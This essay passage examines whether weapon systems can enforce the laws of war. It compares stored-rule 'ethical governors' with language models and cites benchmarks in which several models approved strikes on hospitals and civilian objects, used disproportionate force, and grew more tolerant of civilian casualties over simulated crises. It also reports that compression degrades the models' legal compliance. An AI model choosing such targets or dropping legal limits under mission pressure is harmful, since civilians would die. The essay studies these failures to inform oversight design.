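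But the questions are easier than the decisions a commander has to make. One describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The right answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer by recognising the legal formula, without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive, which is what a commander would want to know. Johns and colleagues accept that a high score is not evidence that a model is ready for autonomous use.

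Models break the law much more often when they have to make the plan themselves. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked what the commander should do. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the law in 92 percent of the places where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 percent. Three models small enough to run on a drone did so in only 31 to 38.5 percent, and often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

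Even in the best of these results, roughly one case in twelve involved a violation. The most common violation was disproportionate force (38 percent), followed by attacks on protected sites (27 percent). Models that identified more of the relevant limits also complied with more of them, so the main fault seems to be a failure to identify that a rule applies.

Three of the nine models tested also graded the answers, so they were partly grading their own work. They used checklists written by military lawyers, which limits this problem. In a trial on 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts 89 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when the same models relied on their own legal judgement.

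Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets over many turns. All three attacked civilian objects, Llama about 3.5 times per simulation on average and Gemini 0.9 times. The models also became more tolerant of civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average casualty value of their strikes rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A limit in a table like the governor's would have stayed the same throughout unless a person changed it.

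Newer models have replaced all of these and would very likely score higher, but the same pattern may persist. Models do best when the question itself points to the law, and worse when they have to notice the legal problem while trying to win a battle.

### Stored rules, prompts and training

These results help clarify what distinguishes a stored rule. Fixed code tests its condition every time, so the same facts always produce the same answer, and staff can see when someone has changed the code.

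A prompt is text that a designer puts into the model's input, such as "never attack a hospital". The model processes it together with the rest of the input and usually complies. Nothing in the software forces it to, and other input, such as an order stressing that the target must not escape, may lead it to do otherwise. Prompts can still help. In tests by Li and colleagues, letting models reason before they answered raised legal compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, apparently because they were more likely to write out the legal limits first.

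A trained disposition is a tendency that the model acquired in training. It has no separate record that a lawyer could read or correct, because it is spread over billions of numbers. It can also weaken for reasons that have nothing to do with law. Engineers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it runs on a small computer. Li and colleagues measured legal compliance before and after doing this:

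| Model | At 16 bits per number | At 4 bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% |

The models' general decisions also got worse, but their legal compliance fell by a larger proportion. Compressing and restoring the governor's database would not change its rules.

A model might do better than the governor in some cases, such as by flagging an attack on the abandoned tank with children on it even though no stored rule mentions them. The checklist trial supports combining the two, with a model establishing the facts and fixed rules determining what follows from them, though 27 scenarios is a small sample. Johns and colleagues likewise recommend a separate program that checks a model's output against doctrine and refers doubtful cases to a person.

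The combination would still fail if the model's answers were wrong. When Li and colleagues inserted contradictory intelligence reports into the scenarios, the models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict. A governor that received only the model's conclusion would have no indication that the conclusion was in doubt. The model should therefore also give the governor its uncertainty, and the rules should take it into account.

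### How the systems compare, and whether any is in service

| System | What people store | What checks it, and when | What its makers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Prohibitions and obligations, each with a condition | A rule interpreter, before each shot | Scripted drone simulations |
| Theorem proving | An ethical code in deontic logic, with facts about the setting | A theorem prover, before each action | A hospital example in software, and later a pair of robots |
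| Approved missions | Goals, next steps and constraints | People before launch, then the robot's software | Simulated missions for maritime robots |
| Verified agents | A ranking of ethical principles | A model checker, during development | Emergencies of an unmanned civilian aircraft |
| Readiness scores | A graph of claims and the evidence for them | Scoring software, before an army fields the weapon | A quadcopter in 215 simulated set-ups |
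| Language models | A prompt, or nothing apart from the trained model | Nothing, unless designers add a checker | Exam questions, planning scenarios and simulated crises |

Apart from the small demonstration by Bringsjord's laboratory, nearly all of this testing took place on computers. None of it involved a live weapon with real civilians present.

No weapon in service is publicly known to use an ethical governor or any of the other systems in the table to enforce the laws of war. Asked whether the Pentagon meant to use his design, Arkin said in Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* that researchers hand in such projects and "get little or no feedback". Armies keep much of their weapons software secret, so a governor could exist without the public knowing. But a government that had one would have an obvious reason to mention it in the UN talks, where critics often argue that autonomous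 weapons cannot follow the law.

Some weapons in service contain simpler stored rules. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes the "doctrine statements" that the crew of a US Navy ship can enter in advance into the Aegis air-defence system. These statements set how the system treats any object that meets certain conditions, such as speed, height and position. They resemble Arkin's mission rules, and show that navies will rely on stored conditions to control lethal force against missiles and aircraft. However, they express a captain's tactics and have no separate layer for the laws of war.

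Pressure to build such a layer is growing. In *Collaboration without over reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) describe a growing demand for military AI that is "lawful by design", and warn that governments may leave too much of the legal work to the companies that supply it. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that states should have to demonstrate, in a way others can verify, that their targeting tools comply with the law. This would be easier with a readable list of constraints than with a trained model, although the state would still have to show how often its sensors supply wrong information.
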